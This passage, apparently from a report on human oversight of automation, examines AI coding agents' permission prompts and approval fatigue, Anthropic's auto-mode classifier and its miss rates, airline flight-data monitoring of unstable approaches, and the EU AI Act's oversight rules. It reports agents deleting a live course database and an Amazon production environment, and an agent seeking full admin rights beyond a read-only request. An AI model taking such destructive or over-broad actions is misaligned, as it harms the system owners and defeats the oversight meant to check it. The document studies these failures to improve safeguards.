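In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent can read project files but must stop before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. In Anthropic's example, an agent is about to test a program, and the screen shows a short description, "Run the test suite", the exact command and a question about whether to proceed. The programmer can answer yes or no, or say yes and tell the software not to ask again about commands of that kind. In Baum and Laux's terms, the prompt is a gate, because the command does not run until someone answers.

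If the programmer chooses "don't ask again" for a command, the software saves an allow-rule, which lets matching commands run without a prompt in later sessions on the same project. Programmers can also write allow-rules by hand, along with rules that make the software always ask or always refuse. Refuse-rules take priority, so a broad refuse-rule overrides a narrower allow-rule. A cautious allow-rule might cover only the test command. A rule that covers every Python program removes most of the protection, since a Python program can delete files or send data to a server.

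The user can also change how the whole session works by switching modes. The main ones are:

| Mode | What happens before an action |
|---|---|
| Manual | The user approves most file edits, commands and network access |
| Accept edits | The agent edits project files freely, and the user approves most other actions |
| Plan | The agent investigates and writes a plan, which the user approves before any edits |
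| Auto | A second AI model reviews the riskier actions and can block them |
| Bypass | Almost every action goes ahead without a prompt or a check |

Anthropic advises using bypass mode only in an isolated environment where the agent cannot do damage. In August 2026 the company began making auto mode the default, and most interactive sessions now start in it. A user who wants to approve each action personally usually has to choose manual mode.

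### What users do with the prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and describes "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented.

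A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. If 5 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of them. A user who approves 97% refuses 30 requests, but the rate doesn't show whether those 30 include the 5 dangerous ones. The increase from 93% to 97% could mean that people were reading less, or that the agent was making fewer bad requests. The rejected plans show that users do object when they have something substantial to judge. But people can reject a plan because they prefer another design, so even users who read everything would probably refuse plans more often than routine commands.

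In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43% had almost equally broad rules for languages such as Python. The share of users with allow-rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. About 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

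Each of these changes reduces interruptions, and as with other shortcuts that cause no visible trouble, the user has little reason to reverse it. At Tokaimura, managers had to rewrite a manual to make a shortcut official, but a programmer can change the rule with one keystroke and needs nobody else's agreement unless the employer has locked the settings.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. At some point in each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

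The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's totals give this breakdown:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both the testers and the software check would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), hardly more than the check alone. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, so the person and the software were not fully independent barriers.

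Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The vigilance research cited by Bainbridge would predict this decline. The check's performance did not change with session length. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Unless the command's timing was random, those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

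Fatigue also cannot explain most of the failures, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Some testers may not have understood what the command would do. Others may have had little reason to care, since the projects were not their own and they would lose nothing if the command deleted everything. The researchers had made the environment safe, and testers could reasonably have assumed this. A programmer at work has more to lose and knows which files matter, but may also be in more of a hurry. Testers could also have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated.

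The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of dangerous commands programmers catch at work. The decline during a session is more likely to apply outside the study, because the testers had equally little at stake throughout. Motivation does not affect the check's 89%, but the researchers chose clearly dangerous commands, and an agent's real mistakes can be harder to recognise.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

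These are shares of flagged sessions, so they do not measure the risk of an ordinary session. If 10 sessions in each mode did serious harm, but the safety systems flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 auto sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. People who choose manual approval may also be doing riskier work. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment that assigned working programmers to one mode or the other.

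### Does supervision weaken or change its form?

Experienced users approve fewer actions individually and interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.

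One interpretation is that users become less vigilant after seeing hundreds of harmless requests, so they stop reading them and eventually turn them off. Anthropic prefers another interpretation, in which experienced users move from approving each step (being in the loop) to watching the work and stepping in when needed (being on the loop).

The way people and agents divide decisions gives this second interpretation some support. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026), a later study of about 400,000 sessions, found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average and sometimes to more than a hundred. Someone who reads every command in such a session may have less attention left for checking whether the agent is solving the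 right problem.

The increase in interruptions is less reassuring than it seems, because a user with auto-approval has to interrupt to object, whereas a user in manual mode can answer no. Interruptions would therefore rise with auto-approval even if people objected no more often. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Most of the common reasons concern getting the work done, and none is specifically about preventing damage. Anthropic adds that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, which need more guidance.

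Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per session by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the AI agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have intervened less because they justifiably trusted a better tool, but the success rate does not measure the risk of a rare disaster.

How much it helps to watch an agent depends on the kind of mistake. If an agent spends twenty minutes building the wrong feature, a user who checks after five can save most of that time. If it deletes a database, the command may finish before anyone can react. Approving a plan beforehand helps only if the plan reveals the danger and the agent follows the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.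 In Claude Code, the first option on the plan approval screen usually also starts auto mode, so a user who picks it may no longer be asked to approve the individual steps.

### A deleted course database

Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation could not correctly distinguish the real system from duplicates that were safe to delete. The agent destroyed the live site's network, its services and a database containing years of course data.

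Someone who approved the plan to remove duplicates might have seen nothing wrong, because the task was sensible and the mistake was in which system the commands would affect. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud support team and took the blame, writing that he had "over-relied on the AI agent". By letting the agent both prepare and carry out the changes, he had removed checks that should have prevented the deletion. He urged other programmers to add safeguards to their work.

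Grigorev had set up the system and was also its user, so there was little dispute about who should have checked the target. The agent still chose destructive commands based on false information, so his admission does not rule out a flaw in the tool. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2025 report of another such loss, in which a coding agent from Replit wiped a live service's database.

### Amazon's Kiro disruption

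Responsibility was harder to settle at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. In December 2025, engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system that customers used. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. According to them, the agent decided to delete the environment and rebuild it, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The agent had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and the change did not need the second person's approval that AWS would normally require.

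Amazon attributed the disruption to "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls. It said the event affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. The company told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. It called AI's involvement a coincidence, saying the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand.

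An engineer with those permissions, as Amazon rightly says, could have deleted the system without an agent, but might also have chosen a less drastic repair or reconsidered while typing the commands. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let an AI agent resolve an issue without intervention, and called the resulting outages small "but entirely foreseeable". Kiro's default prompt protects a system only if the engineer leaves it on and reads it.

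"User error" also covers the conduct of several people. One person let the agent proceed, while others were responsible for the access controls and for allowing a change without a second approval. An engineer who alone answers for all of this becomes a moral crumple zone, although Amazon's statement does not single anyone out. Amazon attributed the incident to user error, but its remedy was broader. It introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems and other safeguards, which would also catch mistakes made without AI.

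The two sides also disagree about whether there was a second incident. The Financial Times reported an outage involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer, and several employees confirmed it. Amazon said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was entirely false.

### The disputed sign-off rule

A similar argument followed outages on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026. A briefing document for an internal meeting linked a "trend of incidents" to changes made with generative AI. The Financial Times, which had seen both versions of the document, reported that this reference disappeared before the meeting (cited in Fortune, 2026). The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for changes made with AI.

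Amazon denied introducing any new approval requirement for engineers who use AI tools. It said only one of the incidents involved such a tool and none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool took from an outdated internal wiki. If this account is correct, a permission prompt would not have helped, because the engineer carried out the action. The failure was closer to automation bias, and the remedy was to correct the guidance.

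Even if the reported rule exists, a second signature would not ensure that dangerous commands are caught. If two reviewers each independently caught 13.6% of them, as the testers did, together they would catch only about 25%. They would catch fewer if each relied on the other to read carefully. Senior engineers also have limited time. Nolan cites a 2025 survey by the technology company Fastly in which nearly 30% of senior developers said that correcting AI output took up most of the time they had saved, compared with 17% of junior developers. If senior engineers had to approve every small change, the people best able to spot a serious error could develop approval fatigue too.

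### Fewer approvals and less access

A better approach is to ask people less often and about more important things. Mitchell and colleagues recommend batch review, in which the agent completes a logical unit of work and then shows all the changes together. They would also require explicit verification before the agent takes a consequential step. A reviewer can more easily judge whether related changes make sense when they appear together than when they arrive as twenty separate prompts.

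Programmers could be asked to approve far fewer actions. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If software asked only about those, a programmer would review about 8 of every 1,000 actions and could give each one far more thought than if they had to review them all. However, an AI model made this estimate from limited context, and a reversible action can still do serious harm before anyone reverses it.

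Limiting an agent's permissions works even when the user is not paying attention. An agent that can read a production database but not write to it cannot delete the data, whatever the user approves. But an agent needs some access to be useful, and people often grant more than the task requires. Anthropic describes an internal case in which an employee asked for read-only access to billing information and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control, which an automated check blocked.

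The mistakes that remain do less harm if they can be undone. Programmers usually keep earlier versions of their code, so they can undo a bad edit, and a tested backup protects a database in a similar way. Engineers can apply a change to a small part of a live system first and have it return to the old version automatically if errors increase. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on agents that help run computer networks and cloud services. It finds fairly strong evidence for agents that retrieve information and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for agents that change live systems. It argues that an agent should receive more authority only with stronger evidence, independent checks and a way to recover.

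### When software does the approving

Automated checks such as Claude Code's auto mode address approval fatigue by making most routine decisions for the user. Auto mode compares each proposed action with a list of dangerous categories and with what the user asked for. For example, an instruction to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a project) would not authorise the agent to delete the copies that colleagues share. The check reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot influence the decision with a persuasive justification. When the check blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent usually looks for a safer method.

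Anthropic tested an early version with two stages. The first decides quickly and errs towards blocking. The second reconsiders anything the first flagged.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

For every 10,000 harmless actions, the second stage reduces false alarms from 850 to 40, but it more than doubles the share of dangerous actions that get through. Uber's engineers made a similar trade-off with their braking delay. Anthropic had a good reason to accept more misses, since users who face constant false alarms may switch to bypass mode, which has hardly any checks.

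The 17% came from only 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had flagged the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. The company described auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise bypass all prompts, but arguably worse for those who review every action carefully. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

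*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes a comparable system at Cursor, which makes a programming tool. Cursor also found that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. Its check blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of conversations have at least one interruption. These figures indicate that the system disturbs users little, but they don't measure how many dangerous actions it misses.

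The programmer and writer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that an automated check is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that the check in Anthropic's experiment still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also worries about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test 72 such scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. Willison wants more independent confirmation and would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

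### What remains for the operator

Auto mode returns to asking the user after the check has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The user then sees few prompts, but they concern actions that the software has repeatedly classified as unsafe. Bainbridge described this arrangement, in which automation leaves the operator with the unusual cases. People might read each prompt more carefully because there are fewer of them, or approve it quickly because the agent has worked well all day. The experiment did not test this, because its testers answered prompts throughout the session.

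Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them, much as Anthropic did with its testers. A reviewer who misses an error could be given a break, a different task or more training. Employers could also watch for reviews that become shorter while approval rates stay the same. Such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and employees may learn to satisfy the measure instead of reviewing better. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend regular practice without the machine, as Bainbridge did, and call for tests of all these measures with AI agents.

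Knowledge of the task seems to help when something goes wrong. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, 15% of the troubled sessions led by experts still ended in verified success, compared with 4% of those led by novices. An AI model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so the two ratings may not be entirely independent. The study also covered only seven months, which is too short to show whether experts keep their knowledge when agents do most of the work.

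The evidence on experienced users covers an even shorter period, about five months. The users who had completed 750 sessions in Anthropic's February 2026 study had all signed up after 19 September 2025.

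## Airlines that monitor flights and protect those who report

Airlines have recorded ordinary flights for decades, so they can look for drift without waiting for an accident. Because the recordings do not show what pilots were thinking, airlines also need crews to describe their own mistakes, and many promise not to punish those who do. Crews almost never follow the rule that they must abandon a landing approach that is not stable by a set height, which makes that rule a good test of these arrangements.

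### What a stable approach requires

Pilots abandon an approach by flying a go-around, in which they add power, climb away and usually try again. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) reproduces the criteria for a stable approach that the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit organisation, recommended in 2000. An aircraft must be stable by 1,000 feet above the airport when the crew is flying on instruments in cloud or poor visibility, and by 500 feet in good visibility.

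By that height the aircraft must be on the correct path and need only small corrections. Its speed must be between the reference landing speed and 20 knots above that, and it must be descending at no more than 1,000 feet a minute. The wheels must be down, the flaps and engine power must be set for landing, and the crew must have finished its briefings and checklists. If any of these criteria is not met, the crew must go around.

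An aircraft that arrives too high or too fast may touch down too far along the runway to stop, and one that is too low or too slow may hit the ground short of the runway. At a normal descent rate of about 700 feet a minute, an aircraft at 500 feet is about 43 seconds from the ground, so the rule makes the crew decide while there is still time.

The Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) reports that about 4% of approaches are unstable and that only about 3% of those lead to a go-around. Out of 10,000 approaches, about 400 are unstable, and crews abandon about 12 of those and continue the other 388.

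Blajev and Curtis estimate that go-arounds could prevent 54% of all accidents. They multiply the 65% of accidents that happen during approach and landing by 83%, which their summary gives as the share of runway excursions (aircraft running off the end or side of the runway) that a go-around would have avoided. But the 83% applies only to excursions, which made up about a third of all accidents, so on that basis the estimate would be nearer 27%. Elsewhere they cite an analysis in which more than 80% of all approach and landing accidents were avoidable, which would support the higher figure. Both estimates rely on the judgment of analysts who already knew how the flights had ended.

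### Why continuing seems reasonable

For the same project, the Presage Group, a consultancy, surveyed 2,340 pilots about unstable approaches they had flown. Some had continued one unstable approach and gone around from another in the previous five years, and the researchers chose at random which of the two each of these pilots would describe.

| Pilots who had done both | Described a go-around | Described continuing |
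|---|---|---|
| Aircraft was off the correct path | 70% | 49% |
| Wind shear (a sudden change in wind) | 20% | 13% |
| Pilots could not see enough outside | 19% | 10% |
| Water, ice or other contamination on the runway | 12% | 6% |
| Average rating of the instability as risky or unmanageable (1 to 6) | 4.2 | 2.4 |

Pilots were more likely to continue when conditions were good, so their decisions partly reflected the danger. Most of those who continued described a normal landing. They reported little pressure from their companies to land, and fewer than half said their company reprimanded pilots for continuing. The other pilot's behaviour seems to have mattered more. Among those who went around, 56% recalled someone prompting the crew to do so, compared with 13% of those who continued.

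Yet the pilots who continued tended to agree afterwards that they should not have. A safe landing had not convinced them that they had decided correctly, which makes it harder to explain their behaviour as simple ignorance of the risk. The survey's weakness is that, although the researchers randomly assigned which event each pilot recalled, the pilots themselves had chosen whether to go around, and they rated the risk after learning the outcome.

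Experience also gives pilots little reason to change. IATA, the airlines' trade association, counted 38.7 million flights and 51 accidents in 2025. If the Foundation's percentages still held, crews continued about 1.5 million unstable approaches that year. Even if all 51 accidents had followed one of these, the chance of an accident would have been about 1 in 29,000. A pilot who makes 12,000 landings in a career might continue more than 450 unstable approaches without an accident. ATSB (2025), Australia's transport safety investigator, cites IATA guidance that successfully completing an unstable approach may reinforce bad practice.

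### How flight data monitoring works

Flight data monitoring lets an airline see what its pilots cannot learn from their own flights. During each flight, a recorder stores measurements such as height, speed, rate of descent, engine power, and landing gear and flap positions. After landing, the airline copies the data to a computer, which works out when the aircraft passed 1,000 and 500 feet and compares the readings at those heights with set limits.

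Suppose an aircraft passes 500 feet at 25 knots above its reference speed, with everything else correct. The software flags an event and grades its severity. An analyst then checks whether the reading is genuine, because a faulty sensor or a brief gust could produce the same reading.

The analyst next looks for patterns across many flights. If an airline makes 2,000 approaches a month to each of two airports, and 60 are unstable at one but 240 at the other, retraining individual pilots is unlikely to solve the problem. Controllers at the second airport may be keeping aircraft too high for too long. In the Presage survey, 35% to 44% of pilots in each group mentioned a late clearance or poor directions from air traffic control. The airline could show the controllers its figures and ask for earlier descents.

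The limits in the monitoring software matter as much as those in the manual. Blajev and Curtis found that many programmes report an approach only if it breaks more than one criterion, and some give only a low-level alert until it breaks three. The rule would have required the aircraft that was 25 knots too fast to go around, but some of these programmes would never have reported it. Blajev and Curtis point out that crews have little reason to worry about approaches that their managers have chosen not to receive reports of.

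### The person who may call the crew

Flight data alone cannot show why a crew flew fast. Many airlines therefore let one trusted person, often called a gatekeeper, link a flight to the names of its pilots. The gatekeeper is usually a pilot whom the union has nominated or accepted. He or she calls the crew, asks what happened and passes the explanation to the safety department without the names.

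Agreements between airlines and unions generally bar managers from using the data for discipline, except in serious cases such as deliberate recklessness. In the United States, the aviation regulator does not use data from approved programmes to punish airlines or pilots, except for criminal or deliberate acts. These exceptions are close to those made in a just culture.

That distinction is hard to apply to unstable approaches, because a pilot who sees that the speed is too high and lands anyway has broken the rule on purpose. If an airline treated every such landing as deliberate misconduct, its protection for pilots who report would cover almost none of the events the airline most needs to understand. Blajev and Curtis recommend that airlines follow up every approach that continues to an unstable landing, without punishing the pilots.

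### Confidential reports and observers

Pilots can also report problems themselves. In the best-known American scheme, NASA receives the reports on behalf of the aviation regulator and removes identifying details before anyone else can use them. NASA cannot discipline pilots, so they have less to fear from reporting to it. The regulator normally waives the penalty for a violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, provided that it was inadvertent and involved neither a crime nor an accident. Many airlines also run their own schemes.

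In a third method, the line operations safety audit, a trained observer sits in the cockpit on ordinary flights with the crew's consent. The observer notes the crew's errors, difficulties such as bad weather, and how the crew dealt with both. The airline receives combined results without names.

| Method | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Flight data | Speeds, heights and settings on every flight analysed, including errors nobody noticed | What the pilots said, knew and intended |
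| Confidential reports | The crew's reasons, and hazards that no sensor measures | Errors the crew did not notice or chose not to report, and how common each problem is |
| Observers | Conversations, skipped checks and problems that the crew solved | Very rare events, and habits that people change when someone is watching |

Crews cannot report errors they do not notice. ATSB's *Flight crew continued unstable approach during Perth landing* describes a Fokker 100 captain who forgot to change an altimeter setting during a descent in April 2025. The captain's altimeter read 300 feet lower than the other pilot's, and neither pilot noticed in two later checks. The wrong setting did not contribute to the unstable approach, but it could have been dangerous in other circumstances.

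Observers can see far more unstable approaches than accidents. One source that Blajev and Curtis cite for the share of crews who continue an unstable approach is a review of 20,000 observations from 100 audits. At a rate of 4%, that many flights would include about 800 unstable approaches but almost certainly no accident. Observers also see crews notice and correct problems, so their records include some of the successful adjustments that Hollnagel says accident reports leave out.

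### The recordings that nobody analysed

These methods help only if someone examines the results. On 22 May 2020, a Pakistan International Airlines (PIA) Airbus A320 from Lahore crashed near Karachi airport, killing all but two people on board. AAIB Pakistan published its final report, *Accident of Pakistan International Airlines Flight PIA 8303*, in 2023.

The crew skipped the approach briefing and talked about other subjects, including the pandemic. They also left a holding pattern in the flight computer, so it planned the descent for a route 23 nautical miles longer than the one they flew. About 15 nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was at around 9,000 feet instead of 3,000. The controller suggested a circle to lose height and later told the crew twice to turn away, but they said they were comfortable and continued.

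The pilots had lowered the wheels early. About 5 nautical miles from the runway, one of them raised the wheels without saying so. The investigators think this was probably the first officer, who seems to have intended to circle. When he asked whether they should, the captain refused. Neither pilot announced at 1,000 or 500 feet that the approach was unstable. One spoken warning about the wheels never sounded because it worked only below 190 knots and the aircraft was flying faster.

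The aircraft slid along the runway on its engines, and the crew then took off again. Both engines had lost their oil and failed within minutes. Airbus calculated that the aircraft could probably have stopped on the runway if its wheels had been down, although the tyres might have burst. A very unstable approach would then have ended in another successful landing, and the airline would probably not have found out how it had been flown.

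PIA analysed fewer than 5% of its flights and had no dedicated analyst. The captain had flown 289 flights in the previous 12 months, and the airline had analysed six of them. After the crash, analysts went through the rest and found repeated alerts for high speed, excessive height and rapid descent, and several unstable approaches that the captain had continued. He had not gone around once. His training record contained no significant concerns, and in 2019 the airline had made him a standards inspector for the A320.

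Analysing six flights gave the airline little chance of noticing this. If 12 of his 289 approaches had been unstable, which is about the industry average, a random sample of six would have missed all 12 about 77% of the time. The evidence existed before the accident, but nobody had reviewed it.

PIA's reporting system was failing too. AAIB Pakistan reports that the European aviation regulator found PIA had processed none of its safety reports since December 2019. Pakistan's own regulator had noticed in its audits that the flight data programme was weak, but had not got the airline to fix it in time. The investigators listed the programme and the regulator's poor oversight of it as contributing causes. By July 2020 the airline was analysing almost all its flights.

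More analysis would probably have revealed the captain's habits, but someone would still have had to act on the findings. So the case is stronger evidence that the airline missed a warning than that monitoring would have prevented the crash.

### Does monitoring change what crews do?

The survey of managers suggests that having a monitoring programme does not by itself make crews comply. Of the 128 managers whose answers Blajev and Curtis analysed, 116 worked for airlines with one, but only 54 of these gave a go-around compliance rate based on their data. Their answers averaged 44%, compared with an industry rate of about 3%. Either these airlines complied far more often than most, or many managers did not know what their own data showed.

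Blajev and Curtis favour the second explanation, though they could not check the answers against the airlines' records. Most invited managers never completed the survey, and those who did were probably more interested in the subject than the rest. The 14 managers who reported rates below 10% felt more urgency about the problem than those who reported higher rates. This could mean that managers become more concerned when they have accurate information, or that concerned managers look up the figures.

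Most airlines and agencies that discussed their figures privately with the project gave compliance rates of 3 to 5%, but a couple of airlines said theirs approached 100%. If that is true, the low industry rate is not inevitable. But Blajev and Curtis do not name these airlines or explain how they measured compliance, so it is impossible to tell whether monitoring, training or a narrower definition of "unstable" produced the result.

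Accident rates cannot settle the question either. IATA reports that the rate fell from 3.72 accidents per million flights in 2005 to 1.32 in 2025, but aircraft, training and safety management also changed over that period. The rate has changed little more recently, and its average for 2016 to 2025 was 1.31, almost the same as the 2025 rate (IATA, 2026). Runway excursions were again among the most common types of accident in 2025, along with tail strikes and landing gear problems.

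A better test would introduce gatekeeper calls at some of an airline's bases before others, in random order, and compare what crews did at each. The airline would already have the data, and unstable approaches are common enough that a difference would show within months.

### Surveillance and targets

An analyst can use a flight recording to identify a difficult airport, but a manager can also use it to build a case against a pilot. Crews who expect this have good reason to say as little as possible when the gatekeeper calls, so limits on access to the recordings matter more than a general promise of trust.

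The protection also puts passengers at risk, though they took no part in the agreement. A captain who continues one unstable approach may have a useful explanation, but one who goes a whole year without ever going around from an unstable approach is a continuing danger. An agreement can start with a private call, require training if the pattern continues, and finally remove protection from a pilot who refuses to change. The gatekeeper's call already provides some accountability in Bovens's sense.

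Another option is to warn the pilots directly. Honeywell makes a system that can announce "Unstable, unstable" in the cockpit as low as 300 feet, and Airbus has one that warns crews when the runway is too short for their speed and height. Neither system requires a manager to see the data. Blajev and Curtis think such systems could be the most effective way to improve go-around decisions, but they present no trial that measured the effect.

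Monitoring can also encourage crews to meet the measured target and neglect what happens next. A pilot who knows that the software checks the speed at 500 feet might fly the correct speed there and then let the aircraft float far down the runway. In a study of 16 years of runway excursions, 52% of landing excursions followed a stable approach. An airline therefore needs to track where and how fast its aircraft touch down, as well as whether they were stable at 500 feet.

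Managers can distort the figures too. Blajev and Curtis want airlines to set targets for go-around compliance, and a manager could meet one by narrowing the definition of an unstable approach. If crews abandon 12 of 400 unstable approaches, the rate is 3%. If the airline then counts only the 100 worst, and these include all 12 go-arounds, the rate rises to 12% although no crew has changed its behaviour. An airline that sets a target should therefore keep the definition fixed and publish the number of unstable approaches next to the percentage.

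### Moving the decision to 300 feet

When 97% of crews break a rule, the rule may be wrong. Many of the pilots who continued told the Presage Group that their company's criteria were unrealistic. They thought an aircraft should be on the right path by about 800 feet, but that they could still correct its speed and rate of descent until about 500 feet. The old criteria were also inconsistent. A crew circling to line up with a runway could still be turning until 300 feet, yet a small speed error at 900 feet required a go-around.

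Full compliance would also bring risks. Crews reported that about one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's limits. If crews abandoned all 400 unstable approaches in every 10,000 approaches, about 40 of those go-arounds might have such an outcome, compared with about one now. Most would harm nobody, but accidents during go-arounds kill more people on average than other approach and landing accidents.

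Blajev and Curtis therefore proposed new criteria that would apply in both good and poor visibility.

| Height | Criteria from 2000 | Proposal from 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 feet | Go around if unstable in poor visibility | Have the wheels and flaps set for landing, or continue only if the aircraft can be stable by 500 feet |
| 500 feet | Go around if unstable in any conditions | Be fully stable, or continue only if this is achievable by 300 feet |
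| 300 feet | Go around if unstable | Go around if unstable, without hesitation |

The proposal is stricter in some ways. It cuts the permitted excess speed from 20 knots to 10. It also requires the pilot who is not flying to announce the aircraft's state at each height, even when all is well. At present many crews speak up only if they see a problem, so silence could mean that the approach is fine, that the pilot who is not flying has not noticed a problem, or that this pilot is reluctant to challenge the captain.

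Blajev and Curtis chose 300 feet by calculating how far an aircraft might sink before it starts to climb. In their worst case, the engines are idling and the aircraft is descending at 1,500 feet a minute, about twice the normal rate. American design standards allow eight seconds for the engines to deliver the power needed for a climb. The aircraft would lose 200 feet in that time, leaving a margin of 100 feet. Two other methods gave losses of about 100 and 64 feet.

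These calculations assume that the crew acts immediately. An aircraft descending at 1,500 feet a minute is 12 seconds from the ground at 300 feet, so a pilot who hesitates for four seconds uses up the whole margin. Pilots might also come to treat 300 feet as they now treat 500. The ATSB investigation report quotes a stricter view, that tolerance of unstable approaches is a serious obstacle to further reducing the risk of accidents.

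The best argument for narrowing the rule is that each violation would then deserve attention. A gatekeeper cannot call the crews of 388 flights in every 10,000, and most of those crews would have little to explain. There should be fewer cases if the rule applied only to approaches still unstable at 300 feet. The Karachi crew would have broken either version of the rule, so the change would not have excused them.

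Unlike the managers at Tokaimura, the Foundation published its reasoning, and the project's review committee recommended a trial in normal operations before the Foundation adopted the new criteria. *Development of Possible Go-Around Criteria for Transport Aircraft*, by NASA researchers, also examines the problem. The Foundation acknowledged that nobody had yet established at what point an unstable approach becomes more dangerous than a go-around. That point can't be determined from pilots' opinions, although these can show which rule pilots would be willing to follow.

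## Laws that require a human overseer

The European Union's main rule on human oversight of automated systems is Article 14 of the AI Act, its 2024 law on artificial intelligence. It covers systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, assesses creditworthiness or forms part of a medical device. The EU is extending a duty of oversight to hiring, lending, policing and other fields that have much less practice than airlines at measuring what overseers do. Airlines can check their oversight of pilots against decades of flight recordings.

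### What the provider must build

The AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. If an employer buys software that ranks job applicants, the software company is the provider, the employer is the deployer, and a recruiter who reviews the rankings may be the overseer.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The provider can build safeguards into the software, such as a screen that holds each rejection until the recruiter confirms it. It can also specify measures for the employer to carry out, such as rechecking a sample of rejections every week.

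The recruiter must be able to understand what the software can and cannot do, interpret its rankings correctly, ignore or reverse them, and stop the system safely. The provider must also enable the recruiter to "remain aware" of automation bias. This requirement is weak, because a person can know about the bias and still give in to it.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces from a street camera to a list of names. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The exception may remove the check where people need it most, because a false match in these fields can lead to arrest or detention.

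The word "separately" affects how many false matches get through. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If the two work independently, both will confirm only 4%. If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and then wrongly agrees 80% of the time, 16% get through. The EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, says that reviewing in sequence leaves time for reflection, while judging simultaneously reduces the influence of the first opinion on the second. Either way, adding a second reviewer can cause more true matches to be rejected. If each confirms 90% of true matches, two independent reviewers will together confirm only 81%.

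### What the deployer must do

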